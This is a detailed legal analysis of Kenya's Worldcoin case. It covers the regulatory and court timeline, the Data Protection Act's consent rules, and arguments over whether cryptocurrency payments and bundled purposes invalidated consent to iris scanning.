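# Consent and payment for biometrics: the legal arguments in Kenya's Worldcoin case

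## What happened in Kenya, and what does the law require of consent?

Worldcoin is a digital identity and cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, renamed it World in October 2024, as Biometric Update reported in *‘We need more Orbs. Lots more Orbs’*. The project issues a credential called World ID, meant to show that its holder is a human who has not signed up before. To check this, an operator uses a device called the Orb to photograph the person's irises and face, and software turns the iris pattern into a code that distinguishes one person from another.

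In Kenya, people who let Worldcoin's Orb scan them received cryptocurrency. The Data Protection Commissioner in 2023 and the High Court in 2025 held that consent given on these terms was invalid under the *Data Protection Act* (2019), which gives effect to the right to privacy in article 31 of the constitution.

The offer was 25 Worldcoin tokens (WLD). In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the Commissioner's side valued them at about 7,000 shillings, or 45 US dollars, while the organisations that brought the case said 50 dollars. The token's price fluctuated. In the High Court's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), the judge recorded it as 180 shillings, which would make 25 tokens worth 4,500 shillings.

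Sources disagree on how many people in Kenya signed up. Fortune (2023), citing Reuters, put the number at more than 350,000. *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, takes the same number from a Capital FM news story and describes it as the sign-ups from a single week. But CIPIT's earlier *Case Commentary on Worldcoin in Kenya*, which summarises a parliamentary inquiry, gives roughly 508,569 verified Kenyan users. The larger figure may include people scanned in the two years before the publicity of July 2023, though CIPIT does not explain the gap.

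### From the first scans to the judgment

The Commissioner's office knew about the scanning for much of those two years. Collection began on 31 May 2021, according to the Communications Authority, Kenya's telecoms regulator. The Commissioner's office discovered it in March 2022 and wrote to Tools for Humanity on 19 April to ask what legal basis and safeguards it had. The company's lawyers sent an impact assessment on 17 June. On 23 June the Commissioner, unsatisfied, told the company to restrict its processing of data about people in Kenya.

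The company said in July that it had stopped Orb sign-ups, but it kept its app running and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September 2022 its lawyers announced it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The next day, the Commissioner's office registered the company's German subsidiary as a data controller (a body that decides why and how to use personal data).

Whether the September announcement defied the June directive depends on how long the restriction lasted. According to the 2025 judgment, it ran until 60 days had passed or the company had supplied a lawful basis, and on that wording it had lapsed in August. But the 2024 ruling quotes the letter itself, which ends "whichever is later". Under the letter's terms, the company still had to give the Commissioner a lawful basis before the restriction ended, which makes the 2025 court's phrase "utter defiance" easier to understand.

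The US parent got its own registration certificate in April 2023. On 30 May the Commissioner ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data and gave them 14 days to prove that people had validly consented. They replied on 16 June, defending their practices. On 24 July Worldcoin launched publicly in more than 20 countries, including Kenya, and around the same time the Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body, took over responsibility for the data. The Commissioner issued a public warning on 28 July. By 1 August thousands of people were queuing outside the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi. IAPP (2023), the publication of an association of privacy professionals, compared the scene to a national election.

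The interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August 2023. But Fortune quoted Worldcoin as saying it had paused "out of an abundance of caution" and to reduce the crowds.

Several proceedings then ran at the same time. The Commissioner asked the High Court to make the companies preserve the data, and on 14 August a judge barred them from collecting more or handling what they held. The next day Parliament set up an ad hoc committee of inquiry. On 24 August five civil society and professional bodies drew up the application that led to the 2025 judgment. The Commissioner cancelled the companies' registration certificates on 5 September, and on 6 September she issued her determination in Complaint 1394 of 2023, an investigation she had opened on her own initiative. JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* summarises the 34-page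 decision, in which she found breaches in registration, the impact assessment, consent and the transfer of data abroad. The parliamentary committee reported on 28 September. According to CIPIT, it concluded that most people who came to be scanned knew too little to give informed consent and that the promised money had swayed them.

The preservation case, [2024] KEHC 312, ended on 25 January 2024, when Justice Kanyi Kimondo ordered the companies to keep everything they had collected from people in Kenya between 19 April 2022 and 8 August 2023. He doubted that participants had given full or informed consent, partly because of the free tokens, but he did not have to rule on whether the consent was valid because he was deciding whether to freeze the data. He was also scathing about the regulator, saying that the Commissioner had registered the companies without proper diligence and that her later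 cancellation was "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence".

In June 2024 prosecutors told the police to close their file, and the chief legal officer of Tools for Humanity, Thomas Scott, said that sign-ups would resume soon, according to a Reuters story that The Eastleigh Voice ran as *Worldcoin to resume Kenya operations after police drop investigation*. They had not resumed when the High Court gave its judgment on 5 May 2025 ([2025] KEHC 5629). In late 2025 *Worldcoin*, in the newspaper Nation, described operations in Kenya as still suspended and the litigation as closed, and mentioned no appeal. A court register would be better evidence that there was no appeal, but the company also complied with the order to erase the data, which it would have had reason to resist if it were fighting the judgment. The Commissioner confirmed the erasure in a notice of 20 January 2026, which Capital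 FM reported in *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026).

### Who sued, and what the court ordered

Five organisations brought the case as a judicial review, a procedure for testing whether a decision was lawful. They were the Katiba Institute, which litigates over the 2010 Constitution; the Law Society of Kenya; the Kenya Human Rights Commission, which is a non-governmental body; the Kenyan section of the International Commission of Jurists; and the Africa Centre for Open Governance.

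The applicants named nine respondents. Five were private: the US and German arms of Tools for Humanity, the Worldcoin Foundation, its British Virgin Islands subsidiary World Assets Limited, and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan company that signed people up. Four were public: the Commissioner, the cabinet secretary for information and communications, the Communications Authority and the Central Bank. Although she was a respondent, the Commissioner supported the applicants on most points, and Justice R.E. Aburili relied heavily on her evidence.

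The applicants were all organisations, and the companies' first defence relied on that. Kenyan law requires a litigant to exhaust other remedies before asking for judicial review. The companies argued that the applicants had skipped the Act's own complaints procedure and had no standing anyway. Justice Aburili replied that section 56 opens that procedure to an aggrieved "data subject", which section 2 defines as a natural person, so an organisation has no remedy there to exhaust. As for standing, articles 22 and 258 of the Constitution allow anyone to sue in the public interest, whether or not they have suffered the injury themselves.

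The first half of that answer is questionable. Under section 8(1)(f) of the Act the Commissioner may receive "any complaint by any person", and under section 9(1)(a) she may investigate on a complaint from a data subject "or a third party". The companies made the related argument that the applicants could have asked her to investigate on her own initiative. The Commissioner argued that section 56 controls who may complain, and the judge agreed without discussing section 9(1)(a). That omission probably didn't affect the result, since the judge also held that a court may waive the exhaustion rule when an important constitutional value is at stake.

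Platinum De Plus separately objected that judicial review is available only against public bodies. The court also rejected this argument, because the Bill of Rights binds private persons and the court could therefore make orders against a private company that had violated it.

The applicants' advocate, Ochiel J. Dudley (2023), had asked for five orders in the *Certificate of Urgency* and accompanying papers, and the court granted three. It quashed the decision to collect and process the data, ordered the five private respondents to destroy the data they held within seven days under the Commissioner's supervision, and issued a prohibition for the future.

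The prohibition follows Dudley's draft almost word for word, and it is narrower than much of the coverage implies. The companies may not use the Orb to collect, process or transfer Kenyan biometric data "without undertaking (or using an inadequate) Data Protection Impact Assessment", or "using consent obtained through inducement of a cryptocurrency". The Worldcoin Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus must also register first. Every part of the order is conditional, although CIPIT presents it as a ban on "any further collection" with the conditions added on top. A registered company could scan irises in Kenya without breaching the prohibition if it had an adequate assessment and consent that it had not obtained by offering the token. It would still need type approval, the technical clearance for communications equipment, which the court found that the Orb lacked.

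The court refused the other two requests. It did not cancel the registration certificates because the Commissioner had already done so. The applicants had also asked that the cabinet secretary be made to publish guidelines on the commercial use of personal data within 12 months. Under section 37(3), the cabinet secretary only "may" issue such guidelines, and the court declined to order them after the Commissioner described her efforts to get legislation on the subject and the amendments that the Act needed. Each party paid its own costs.

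### What counts as consent under the Act

Section 2 of the Act defines consent as an "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed indication of the data subject's wishes". The person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence is not enough. Consent must meet all five conditions, so it is not valid if someone understands a form but is not free to refuse it, or agrees freely to something that nobody has explained.

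Section 30 permits a controller to process personal data if the person consents for one or more specified purposes, or without consent if the processing is necessary on one of several other grounds. These include performing a contract with the person, complying with a legal obligation, protecting someone's vital interests, carrying out public tasks, doing research or journalism, and pursuing the controller's legitimate interests unless the harm to the person makes the processing unwarranted. Under regulation 5 of the Government of Kenya's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) (the General Regulations), a controller may rely on only one of these other grounds at a time and must choose it before the processing starts. Further rules apply to sensitive personal data, which includes biometric data.

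A controller that does rely on consent comes under section 32, which has four parts:

1. The controller or processor (a body that handles data on a controller's behalf) bears the burden of proving that the person consented to processing for a specified purpose.
2. The person may withdraw consent at any time, unless the Act provides otherwise.
3. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.
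4. In deciding whether consent was free, one must take into account, "among others", whether a contract or service was conditional on consent to processing that the contract did not need.

Under the fourth part, the condition is a factor to weigh, and its presence does not automatically make consent void. The words "among others" also allow for considerations that Parliament did not list.

Under Regulation 4 of the General Regulations, before asking for consent, the controller or processor must tell the person who it is, what type of data it collects and the purpose of each processing operation. It must also disclose any sharing with third parties, any relevant automated decision-making and the possible risks of transfers abroad where safeguards are missing. It must explain the right to withdraw and the consequences of giving, withholding or withdrawing consent. It can give this information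 in writing, orally, or by audio or video. It must then make sure that the person has the capacity to consent, does so voluntarily, and agrees to the specific purpose.

Regulation 4(4) deals with freedom in particular. Consent counts as freely given unless:

- (a) the controller presumes it because the person did not object;
- (b) it comes as a non-negotiable part of the terms and conditions for processing;
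- (c) the person cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment";
- (d) the controller or processor merges several purposes without seeking specific consent for each;
- (e) the person's intention is ambiguous.

The list includes neither payment nor inducement. Anyone arguing that a reward makes consent unfree has to bring it under one of these five headings, or rely on the word "free" in section 2 and the open-ended test in section 32(4). Regulation 4(4) treats consent as free unless a listed exception applies, whereas section 32(1) puts the burden of proof on the controller. Since regulations rank below the statute, the burden should stay with the controller. The General Regulations took effect on 14 January 2022, more than seven months after the first scans, so the earliest sign-ups took place under the Act alone.

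### The commentators

Most of the published legal argument about this consent predates the 2025 judgment, and of the main commentators, only Dudley took part in the case. Dudley wrote in August 2023 as the applicants' advocate, in pleadings, which need not present the other side. Gabriel Mwangi disputed the Commissioner's determination a few months after she issued it, in *Does section 32 (4) of the Data Protection Act Outlaw Trading*, a commentary for the law firm Mohammed Muigai LLP. He mentions no role in the proceedings. Amit Gadhia, a Nairobi lawyer qualified in Kenya and England, wrote the IAPP article, also in 2023. He also advises the Kenyan government, according to IAPP's *Amitkumar Gadhia, AIGP, CIPP/E*. CIPIT, which was not a party, published one commentary in late 2023 and another on 11 September 2025, after the judgment, when it could draw on the court's reasoning.

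## Did payment in tokens make the consent invalid?

The applicants had no rule on payment to rely on, so they had to apply rules about other things to the tokens. Dudley argued in the pleadings that the payment was, on its face, a sign that nobody had lawfully consented.

Dudley based one argument on regulation 4(4)(b), saying that the tokens were a non-negotiable part of the terms and conditions for processing. But the paragraph concerns non-negotiable consent, not fixed rewards. It also cannot mean that consent is invalid whenever processing depends on it, because a controller that relies on consent can never process data without it. It makes more sense as a rule against including consent in terms that people must accept as a whole. The companies came close to admitting that they had done this. According to the High Court of Kenya, they told the Commissioner in June 2023 that users had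 to agree to the terms and conditions and the privacy notice to access the World App and its wallet. That requirement would have been just as much of a problem if the companies had offered no tokens.

The applicants also relied on regulation 4(4)(c), which applies when a person cannot refuse or withdraw consent "without detriment". They said the detriment was losing the tokens. Someone who refuses the scan is no worse off than before. She has missed a gain, and if that is a detriment, then any reward for consent, however small, makes the consent invalid. The regulation doesn't define "detriment", but a drafter who wanted to ban rewards could have done so more directly. Someone who withdraws later is worse off only if she has to give the tokens back. Platinum De Plus said that users could withdraw and delete their data through official channels, while the applicants said they had no realistic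 way to do so. The judge made no finding that anyone had to return tokens.

The applicants' argument about need was stronger. Regulation 36 requires controllers to give people the highest degree of autonomy over their data and to guard against exploiting their needs or vulnerabilities. Dudley argued that Worldcoin had exploited people's needs and vulnerabilities by offering cryptocurrency, and that this violated the right to dignity in article 28 of the Constitution and was an abuse of power. This argument is attractive because it doesn't make every reward exploitative. Whether a reward is exploitative depends on who gets the offer and how badly they need the money.

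For the same reason, it needs evidence about the people in the queue, and the applicants filed very little. Their supporting affidavit came from a lawyer at the Katiba Institute, who described the companies' structure and the regulators' warnings but gave no account from anyone who had stood in front of an Orb. Better evidence existed elsewhere. Parliament's committee heard witnesses describe the exercise, according to CIPIT. Gadhia, in the IAPP article, wrote that most Kenyans live on 2.15 dollars a day, which would make the offer worth about 23 days' living expenses. The 2.15-dollar figure was the World Bank's line for extreme poverty at the time, so the comparison probably fits poor Kenyans better than the majority.

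The applicants also argued that nobody can waive a fundamental right, citing a 1959 Indian tax case, *Basheshar Nath v Commissioner of Income Tax Delhi*. If agreeing to an iris scan waives the right to privacy, then unpaid consent is void too, and Parliament achieved nothing by making consent a lawful ground for processing in section 30. A person who consents is more naturally seen as using her right to control her data, especially as she can change her mind later. The judge did not take up the waiver argument.

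As a fallback, Dudley argued that even if a company could buy consent, Worldcoin had not paid for it. The Central Bank of Kenya Act defines a payment as a transfer of currency, and Worldcoin had used "bitcoins". (The tokens were WLD, a different cryptocurrency.)

The companies relied on the same fact for the opposite purpose. Thomas Scott of Tools for Humanity said in an affidavit that participation was voluntary and informed, and denied that anyone had exchanged fiat currency (money issued by a state) for personal data. Both sides' arguments from this fact are weak, because people could convert the tokens into ordinary money, and an offer doesn't have to be legal tender to tempt someone. Scott's claim that people took part voluntarily is a better answer, but under section 32(1) the companies had to prove it.

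### From "influence" to a finding

The Commissioner's position hardened over five weeks. On 2 August 2023 she and the Communications Authority said jointly that obtaining consent in exchange for a monetary reward "borders on inducement". In her determination of 6 September, which Mwangi quotes, she found that the companies had made the tokens conditional on consent to biometric processing. Because people could convert the tokens into legal tender, she wrote, the companies had put themselves in "a position of innate economic influence", which brought "an element of influence" to bear on people's free will.

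That standard is easy to meet, because any price influences the person who accepts it. In this passage the Commissioner gave no way to distinguish ordinary influence from the kind that stops consent from being free.

In court, her lawyers added that Worldcoin paid Orb operators for each person they enrolled, and argued that the tokens and commissions together breached regulation 4(4). They described the regulation as prohibiting consent "tied to inducements", which goes further than its five headings support. The commissions are a good reason to doubt what operators told people, but it is harder to see how they pressured someone who didn't know about them.

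Justice Aburili dealt with payment in paragraphs 179 to 190 of the judgment. She began cautiously, writing that the tokens raised "concerns" and "questions" about whether people had consented freely. In paragraph 186 she wrote that people may feel pressure to agree because the offer "could be seen as an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who know nothing about their rights. In the next sentence she wrote that this "clearly indicates" that the consents were not free, because people "might feel they need to agree" to get the reward.

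So the judge went from what people might feel to a firm finding about what happened, without evidence of what anyone did feel. The only case she cited in these paragraphs, *Google Spain*, is a 2014 European ruling about removing search results and has nothing to do with payment.

The judge could have reached the same result on sounder grounds. Since the companies bore the burden of proof under section 32, she could have held that a large offer to poor people raised serious doubt about their consent, and that the companies had produced nothing to dispel it. But she did not mention section 32 in her reasoning on consent. She also did not separate the problem of payment from that of poor disclosure. In paragraph 189 she objected to incentives "without adequate transparency", which suggests that better explanations might have helped. In paragraph 190 she condemned the tokens more broadly, as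 a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" around the spirit of the law.

### Mwangi's objection

Mwangi's target is the Commissioner's reading of section 32(4), the provision on contracts that are conditional on consent to unnecessary processing.

He reads the section as covering a person who doesn't want to hand over her data but has to, because a company has made it a condition of some other contract. His example is a navigation app that requires a fingerprint. The app can give directions without one, so the fingerprint is an unnecessary condition, and consent to it is suspect.

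He argues that Worldcoin's offer was different because people gave their biometric data in exchange for something valuable, which he calls "simply trade in biometric data". The data was the subject of the deal, so the demand for it was not attached to any other contract. He concludes that section 32(4) does not invalidate consent to such a trade "without more", and that the Commissioner may have unintentionally outlawed trade in biometric data, and perhaps in personal data generally.

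Mwangi compares the result to the general ban on selling human organs, and wonders whether people resist a trade in data from the same instinct that makes many of them oppose a trade in body parts. He cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that "my" data is mine in the way my hand is, not the way my car is, because personal information helps to make me who I am. Mwangi leaves that question open. He objects that Parliament, as he reads the Act, had already treated personal data as property that people can trade and set out to regulate its commercial use, while the Commissioner's determination implied the other view. He would like Kenya to settle the matter while its data protection law is still new.

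He says that the Commissioner was right on most issues. He agrees that people do not consent when someone else downloads the app and accepts the terms for them without explanation. He also agrees that the Worldcoin Foundation should have registered before taking over as controller, and that before continuing it should have either done its own impact assessment or shown that the earlier one covered similar operations.

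### Does section 32(4) reach a sale?

The wording partly supports Mwangi. If the contract is to exchange a scan for tokens, the scan is half of the contract, so it makes little sense to ask whether the contract requires it.

But this depends on how one describes the deal. Afriwise's *When Yes means No*, an article on Kenyan data protection, says that the Commissioner considered consent "as a condition to access financial benefits", which sounds much more like the situation in section 32(4). The Commissioner's lawyers told the court that the companies themselves had called the distribution of WLD a core part of the project. If the service was handing out tokens, it didn't need iris scans, because a token can be sent to any wallet. The companies could reply that they needed the scans to stop people from claiming twice. Section 32(4) doesn't set out how to choose between these descriptions.

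The navigation app is also a problem for Mwangi's reading. Its owner could rewrite the terms to say that the company buys fingerprints and provides directions as payment. On his reading, the demand would then be an open trade and section 32(4) would no longer apply, though nothing would have changed for the user. Mwangi needs a way to tell a real sale from a side condition disguised as one, but he doesn't give one.

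A bigger problem is that section 32(4) names only one factor, "among others". Even if he is right about that factor, the consent could still be invalid, because it must also be "free" under section 2 and avoid the five circumstances in regulation 4(4), which he does not discuss. Regulation 4(4) opens with "Pursuant to section 32(4)", so he might answer that it has the same narrow scope, but "among others" is probably wide enough to support the longer list.

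Mwangi's phrase "without more" may allow a court to find the Nairobi offer invalid while leaving other trades in data valid. The "more" could be the exploitation of someone's need. Mwangi opens his commentary with *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Shylock lends money against a pound of Antonio's flesh, and explains that courts can set aside such a bargain when the stronger party has exploited its position. He uses the story mainly to introduce the comparison with body parts, but it would also help the applicants.

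The High Court of Kenya did not answer him. In its reasoning on consent, the court relied on section 2, on regulation 4 in general, and on the requirement in regulation 4(3)(c) that consent be specific. It did not interpret section 32(4) or say which paragraph of regulation 4(4), if any, the tokens fell under, so it did not rule on the detriment argument either.

The companies did not put Mwangi's argument to the court either, as far as the judgment shows. To do so, they would have had to admit that they were buying biometric data, and their public position was the opposite. The chief executive of Tools for Humanity told Parliament's committee that Worldcoin "does not and never will involve the collection or selling of data", according to allAfrica.

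### One scan, three offers

Suppose a woman in Nairobi understands what the Orb does, and the operator asks her to consent to a single purpose. She can have her data deleted later and still keep anything she has received. These assumptions remove the other faults in the Kenyan sign-ups, so only the payment varies.

If the operator offers her nothing, neither Mwangi nor the applicants would have any reason to call her consent unfree.

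If the operator offers 25 WLD for a scan, Mwangi would say that section 32(4) does not invalidate the consent, because the person scanned is openly exchanging the scan for tokens. On the applicants' reading of regulation 4(4)(c), the consent is invalid because that person would lose about 7,000 shillings by refusing.

If the tokens were replaced with a shop voucher for 200 shillings, Mwangi's answer would be the same. The applicants' answer would also be the same, because a person who refused would lose the voucher, and their argument about detriment has no minimum amount. Their argument seems too strict, because it would make consent invalid over such a small payment.

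The voucher also shows that paragraph 186 of the judgment contains two different tests. Under the judge's first sentence, the woman's consent is probably valid, because few people would find 200 shillings irresistible. Under the next sentence it is invalid, because she still receives the reward only if she agrees. The first test is better but awkward to apply, because the result depends on how poor she is and on the price of WLD that day, and a company scanning hundreds of thousands of people can't look into each one's finances.

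Shops that run reward schemes may avoid the problem by not relying on consent. ODPC's *Guidance Note on Processing by MSMEs* (2025), which the Commissioner's office wrote for micro, small and medium-sized businesses, gives the example of a grocer whose loyalty programme collects names, contact details and purchase histories. The grocer relies on its legitimate interests, after weighing them against its customers' privacy, and lets customers opt out. Those data are very different from an iris scan, and the Commissioner had already rejected legitimate interests as a basis for Worldcoin's processing, partly because the company could have achieved the same goal less intrusively.

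### What Kenya has not regulated

Section 37 of the Act, headed "Commercial use of data", gives Mwangi some support. It lets a company use personal data commercially with the person's express consent, so Parliament expected companies to make money from data. But the section covers what a company does with data it has already obtained under the Act, not whether it may pay people to obtain that data.

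The Government of Kenya filled in part of section 37 through regulations 14 to 18. These define commercial use broadly, as any use that advances commercial or economic interests, but deal almost entirely with direct marketing, including catalogues, targeted advertisements and how people can opt out. The permission to use data for direct marketing excludes sensitive personal data, which is hard to reconcile with a free market in iris scans. A company that uses personal data commercially without consent risks a fine of up to 20,000 shillings, six months in prison for those responsible, or both. None of these rules specifies how much a company may offer for data, whether it may offer cryptocurrency, or what happens to the reward if the person withdraws.

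The applicants hoped guidelines under section 37(3) would fill this gap. The court declined to order the government to issue them (paragraph 207(e) of the judgment), although at least one press report said it had.

The cabinet secretary does not appear to have issued any guidelines on commercial use since. In May 2026, ODPC's *Guidelines* page listed notes on consent and on biometric data but nothing on commercial use. An undated article by the law firm Oraro, *Beyond the Text of the Law*, also describes the guidelines as still unpublished. ODPC's *Guidance Notes for Data Protection Policies* (2026) comes closest, with a heading on the commercial use of personal and sensitive data that shares a page with vendor management and data sharing. Even a fuller treatment there would not be the guidelines section 37(3) describes, because that section gives the power to issue them to the cabinet secretary,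 in consultation with the Commissioner.

Regulators in Italy and Brazil objected to the same payment. In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, warned the Worldcoin Foundation that scanning people there would probably breach European law, and said the promise of free tokens made it harder for people to consent freely. In January 2025 Brazil's authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other financial compensation for iris scans. It reasoned that payment could interfere with people's free choice, particularly if they were vulnerable. The Brazilian order did not prohibit unpaid scanning. Its wording would probably cover the 200-shilling voucher as well as the tokens.

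## Did people know what they were agreeing to?

Consent under the Act has to be informed and specific as well as free, so the Kenyan sign-ups could have been unlawful even if Worldcoin had paid nobody. In paragraph 182 of the 2025 judgment, the High Court of Kenya listed five things that people must know before they consent:

1. what data the company is collecting;
2. why it wants the data;
3. how it will use the data and, if relevant, share it;
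4. the potential risks;
5. that they can withdraw consent at any time.

The list is shorter than the one in regulation 4. Most importantly, it omits the identity of the controller, which in Kenya changed around the time of the public launch. The judge also wrote that people must "fully understand" what they are agreeing to, whereas regulation 4 only requires the company to inform them. Few people fully understand how software turns an iris into a code, so her words make more sense as a requirement for a clear explanation, which a company can give and a court can check.

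The companies had explained a good deal in writing. The exhibits to Katiba Institute's *Judicial Review Application No E119 of 2023* (2023) include the Tools for Humanity privacy notice that took effect on 19 June 2023. It listed the data the company collected through its app, three risks of sending data abroad and a way to delete data in the app's settings. But it didn't describe the Orb's scans, which the companies covered in a separate consent form. It also mentioned the right to revoke consent only in a section for people protected by European law, which a reader in Nairobi would have had little reason to read.

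Under section 32(1), the companies had to prove that people had consented. The Commissioner's lawyers cited *Orange România*, a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, on this point. In that case, a phone company had kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on contracts with a ticked box recording their consent. The court held that the contract did not prove consent if the company had ticked the box itself before the customer signed. Kenyan courts don't have to follow the ruling, but its facts are close to what investigators reported in Kenya.

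Justice Aburili did not use it in her reasoning. She cited *Google Spain*, the ruling about search results, as authority that consent must be clear and specific. The case doesn't support that point, because the European court considered whether Google's legitimate interests could justify the processing, and Google had not relied on consent. The mistake has little effect, because section 2 of the Act already requires consent to be specific.

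### At the Orb

The most damaging evidence came from a joint investigation by several state bodies, including the Communications Authority, the Central Bank and the Commissioner's office. According to the Commissioner's submissions, the investigators reported that some "Worldcoin staff" had installed the app for users, accepted the terms and conditions for them, and scanned their irises without adequately explaining the process or its purpose. The report was attached to the affidavit of Thomas Scott, the companies' own chief legal officer.

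Under section 2, a person consents by her own statement or clear affirmative action. An operator could still help someone who struggles with a smartphone by explaining the terms aloud and tapping the screen once she has agreed. But if he accepts terms he hasn't explained, she has agreed at most to look into the Orb.

How often this happened is less clear. The investigators wrote that "some" staff did it, while the judge wrote in paragraph 181 that agents "often" did. She gave Platinum De Plus as an example, although the passage she had from the investigators did not name that company.

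Platinum De Plus replied that it had only marketed Worldcoin. Its director, Charles Wanjagi Mburu, swore that the company had not collected or processed personal data. That is hard to reconcile with a Worldcoin presentation that Katiba Institute filed with the pleadings. In the presentation, Worldcoin praised Wanjagi by name for leading a team that had processed more than 15,000 sign-ups. Worldcoin also described operators helping people to download the app, set up accounts and verify themselves at an Orb.

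The same presentation gives some reason to doubt that every sign-up was rushed. Wanjagi had a team of 30, and the company had worked with Worldcoin for nearly a year. This works out to about 500 sign-ups per team member, or roughly two per working day, which would have left plenty of time to explain things. But the presentation dates from before the public launch, and an operator facing the crowds of August 2023 would have had much less time.

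An operator might also have had a reason to hurry if he earned a commission on each sign-up, as the Commissioner's lawyers argued from Worldcoin's website. He would then have earned nothing for a careful explanation that ended in a refusal. But the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024) refers to agents working for "a daily commission". Payment per sign-up would be evidence of a motive, but the investigators' report is better evidence of what operators did.

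Some operators could not have properly explained how Worldcoin would use people's data, because they misunderstood what it kept. Kelvin Olende of Sense Marketing, another company that recruited people for Worldcoin, said in an affidavit in the 2024 case that his firm understood that the Orb "does not store any data" and that all scans were deleted after verification. The firm's chief executive told MPs much the same, according to the Parliament of Kenya. This may have been nearly true of the device, but it was misleading about the project. According to Worldcoin's presentation, a code derived from the iris always remained, and people's images went to the company's servers if they agreed to "data custody".

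The privacy notice gives some support to Platinum De Plus's claim that users could withdraw and delete their data, and in the presentation Worldcoin promised to delete stored images on request. It made no such promise about the iris code, which it needed to stop people from signing up twice. CIPIT reports that the parliamentary committee could not establish whether people could have their stored data deleted. The deletion that followed the judgment shows only that the companies could erase data under a court order. Even if users could withdraw later, that would not make up for any information they lacked when they joined.

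### What the parliamentary committee found

According to Mureithi (2024), in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*, the committee concluded that most people had known too little to give informed consent. It had heard from officials, experts and Kenyans who had registered, and had questioned three Tools for Humanity executives.

Testimony from people who registered is good evidence that some of them did not understand what they were agreeing to. It is weaker evidence that "most" did not, because neither Mureithi nor CIPIT mentions a survey, and a handful of witnesses can't represent half a million users.

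The committee's legal conclusions may also be unreliable. John Walubengo, an ICT lecturer who summarised its report, noticed errors in it, such as the belief that the Commissioner authorises companies to operate in Kenya, when she only registers them as data controllers or processors. Such errors don't undermine the witnesses' accounts of their own sign-ups.

### One form, several purposes

The strongest objection to the consent doesn't depend on what any operator did. It comes from a document that the companies gave the Commissioner, the Worldcoin Data Consent Form, version 2.2. According to her lawyers, it sought a single consent to all of the following:

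- calculating identifiers from people's irises and comparing them;
- improving algorithms;
- training AI models on iris images;
- detecting whether a user is human;
- training staff.

In the introduction, users also agreed to the transfer of their iris data to Germany and other countries to train neural networks. At the end, they explicitly consented to sending it to countries including the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

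To comply with regulation 4(4)(d), which bars merging purposes, the companies could have first asked to use the scan to check that someone was human and had not signed up before. They could then have asked separately about improving the software, training AI models and training staff, and let people refuse any of these without losing the World ID. They would also have needed to explain each transfer abroad alongside the purpose it served. Someone might be happy for a computer in Germany to compare her iris code with others, but object to an engineer in India studying a photograph of her eye.

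The companies' best answer would have been that data custody was optional, though the judgment does not record them making this argument. In the presentation, Worldcoin told people they could choose whether their images left the Orb, and the Commissioner's enforcement notice of September 2023 also refers to users "opting into" custody. If people signed the form only when they chose custody, anyone who objected to AI training could have declined and still received a World ID. But the presentation described custody as a way for people to "backup" their images, without mentioning AI or staff training. A person who wanted only the backup would still have had to accept the other uses.

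The Communications Authority made the same objection to the form as the Commissioner. The applicants' version was weaker, because they complained that Worldcoin had merged three products (the token, World ID and the World App), and one product can involve several purposes.

Justice Aburili accepted the objection in a single paragraph, without describing the form. Her statement of the rule is also too strict. She wrote that people must consent separately to each "processing operation", but the Act counts collecting, recording and storing data as separate operations, so requiring consent for each would be impractical. The regulations require specific consent for each purpose. The form would fail that test too, for everyone who signed it, regardless of how patient the operator was.

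According to CIPIT's summary of the committee's report, nobody asked people to consent to the transfer of their data abroad, but the form did include that request. Some people may never have seen it if operators were tapping through the screens for them.

### English, Kiswahili and capacity

Amit Gadhia, writing for IAPP (2023), argued that people's capacity to consent was open to challenge because of language. He wrote that Worldcoin's privacy notice was in English, the primary language of less than 4% of Kenyans, and not in Kiswahili or any other indigenous language.

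Gadhia gives no source for the figure, and even if it is right, first language is a poor measure of understanding. English is an official language in Kenya, and schools teach mainly in English after the early years, so many people read it well as a second or third language. Kiswahili is not the first language of most Kenyans either, so by Gadhia's measure most of them would not understand a notice in Kiswahili, though far more of them probably would.

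A better test would be whether people could explain the notice after reading it. Many native English speakers would struggle to understand its references to "EU Standard Contractual Clauses" and decisions on the adequacy of foreign privacy laws. The General Regulations require clear, simple and plain language, and a legal notice can fail that requirement in any language. But they also allow a company to inform people orally, so an operator who explained the scan accurately in Kiswahili could have made up for an English notice. Worldcoin claimed in its presentation that it translated all its materials into local languages. If it did, the companies could have answered Gadhia by producing the Kiswahili version.

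Gadhia's argument is really about comprehension rather than capacity, which is a person's legal ability to make a decision. Adults normally have capacity whether or not they can read English. If being unable to read English took it away, many of their other contracts would also be in doubt. The remedies differ too, since a company can help someone who doesn't understand by explaining better, but a person without capacity needs somebody else to decide for her.

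Children are the clearest example, because section 33 of the Act requires a parent or guardian's consent before a company processes a child's data. The parliamentary committee noted that Worldcoin might have registered minors, according to The Standard's *Worldcoin saga turns spotlight on Kenya's data privacy challenges*. In its notice, Tools for Humanity barred under-18s and relied on age-detection software, instructions to operators and users' own confirmation of their age, which is no safeguard if the operator is holding the phone and can confirm for them.

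### CIPIT's account and its remedies

CIPIT's commentary is a convenient summary of the judgment, but it sometimes presents the applicants' submissions as the court's findings. It cites paragraph 17 for a finding that Worldcoin gave misleading information when it registered, but there the judge was only setting out the applicants' argument. She made no such finding, and this matters because knowingly giving false information in an application to register is an offence. CIPIT also cites paragraph 11 for a finding that Worldcoin had merged the purposes of World ID, the World App and the token, which was again the applicants' argument. The judge did find in paragraph 191 that the consent was not specific, but she did not adopt the applicants' account of the three products.

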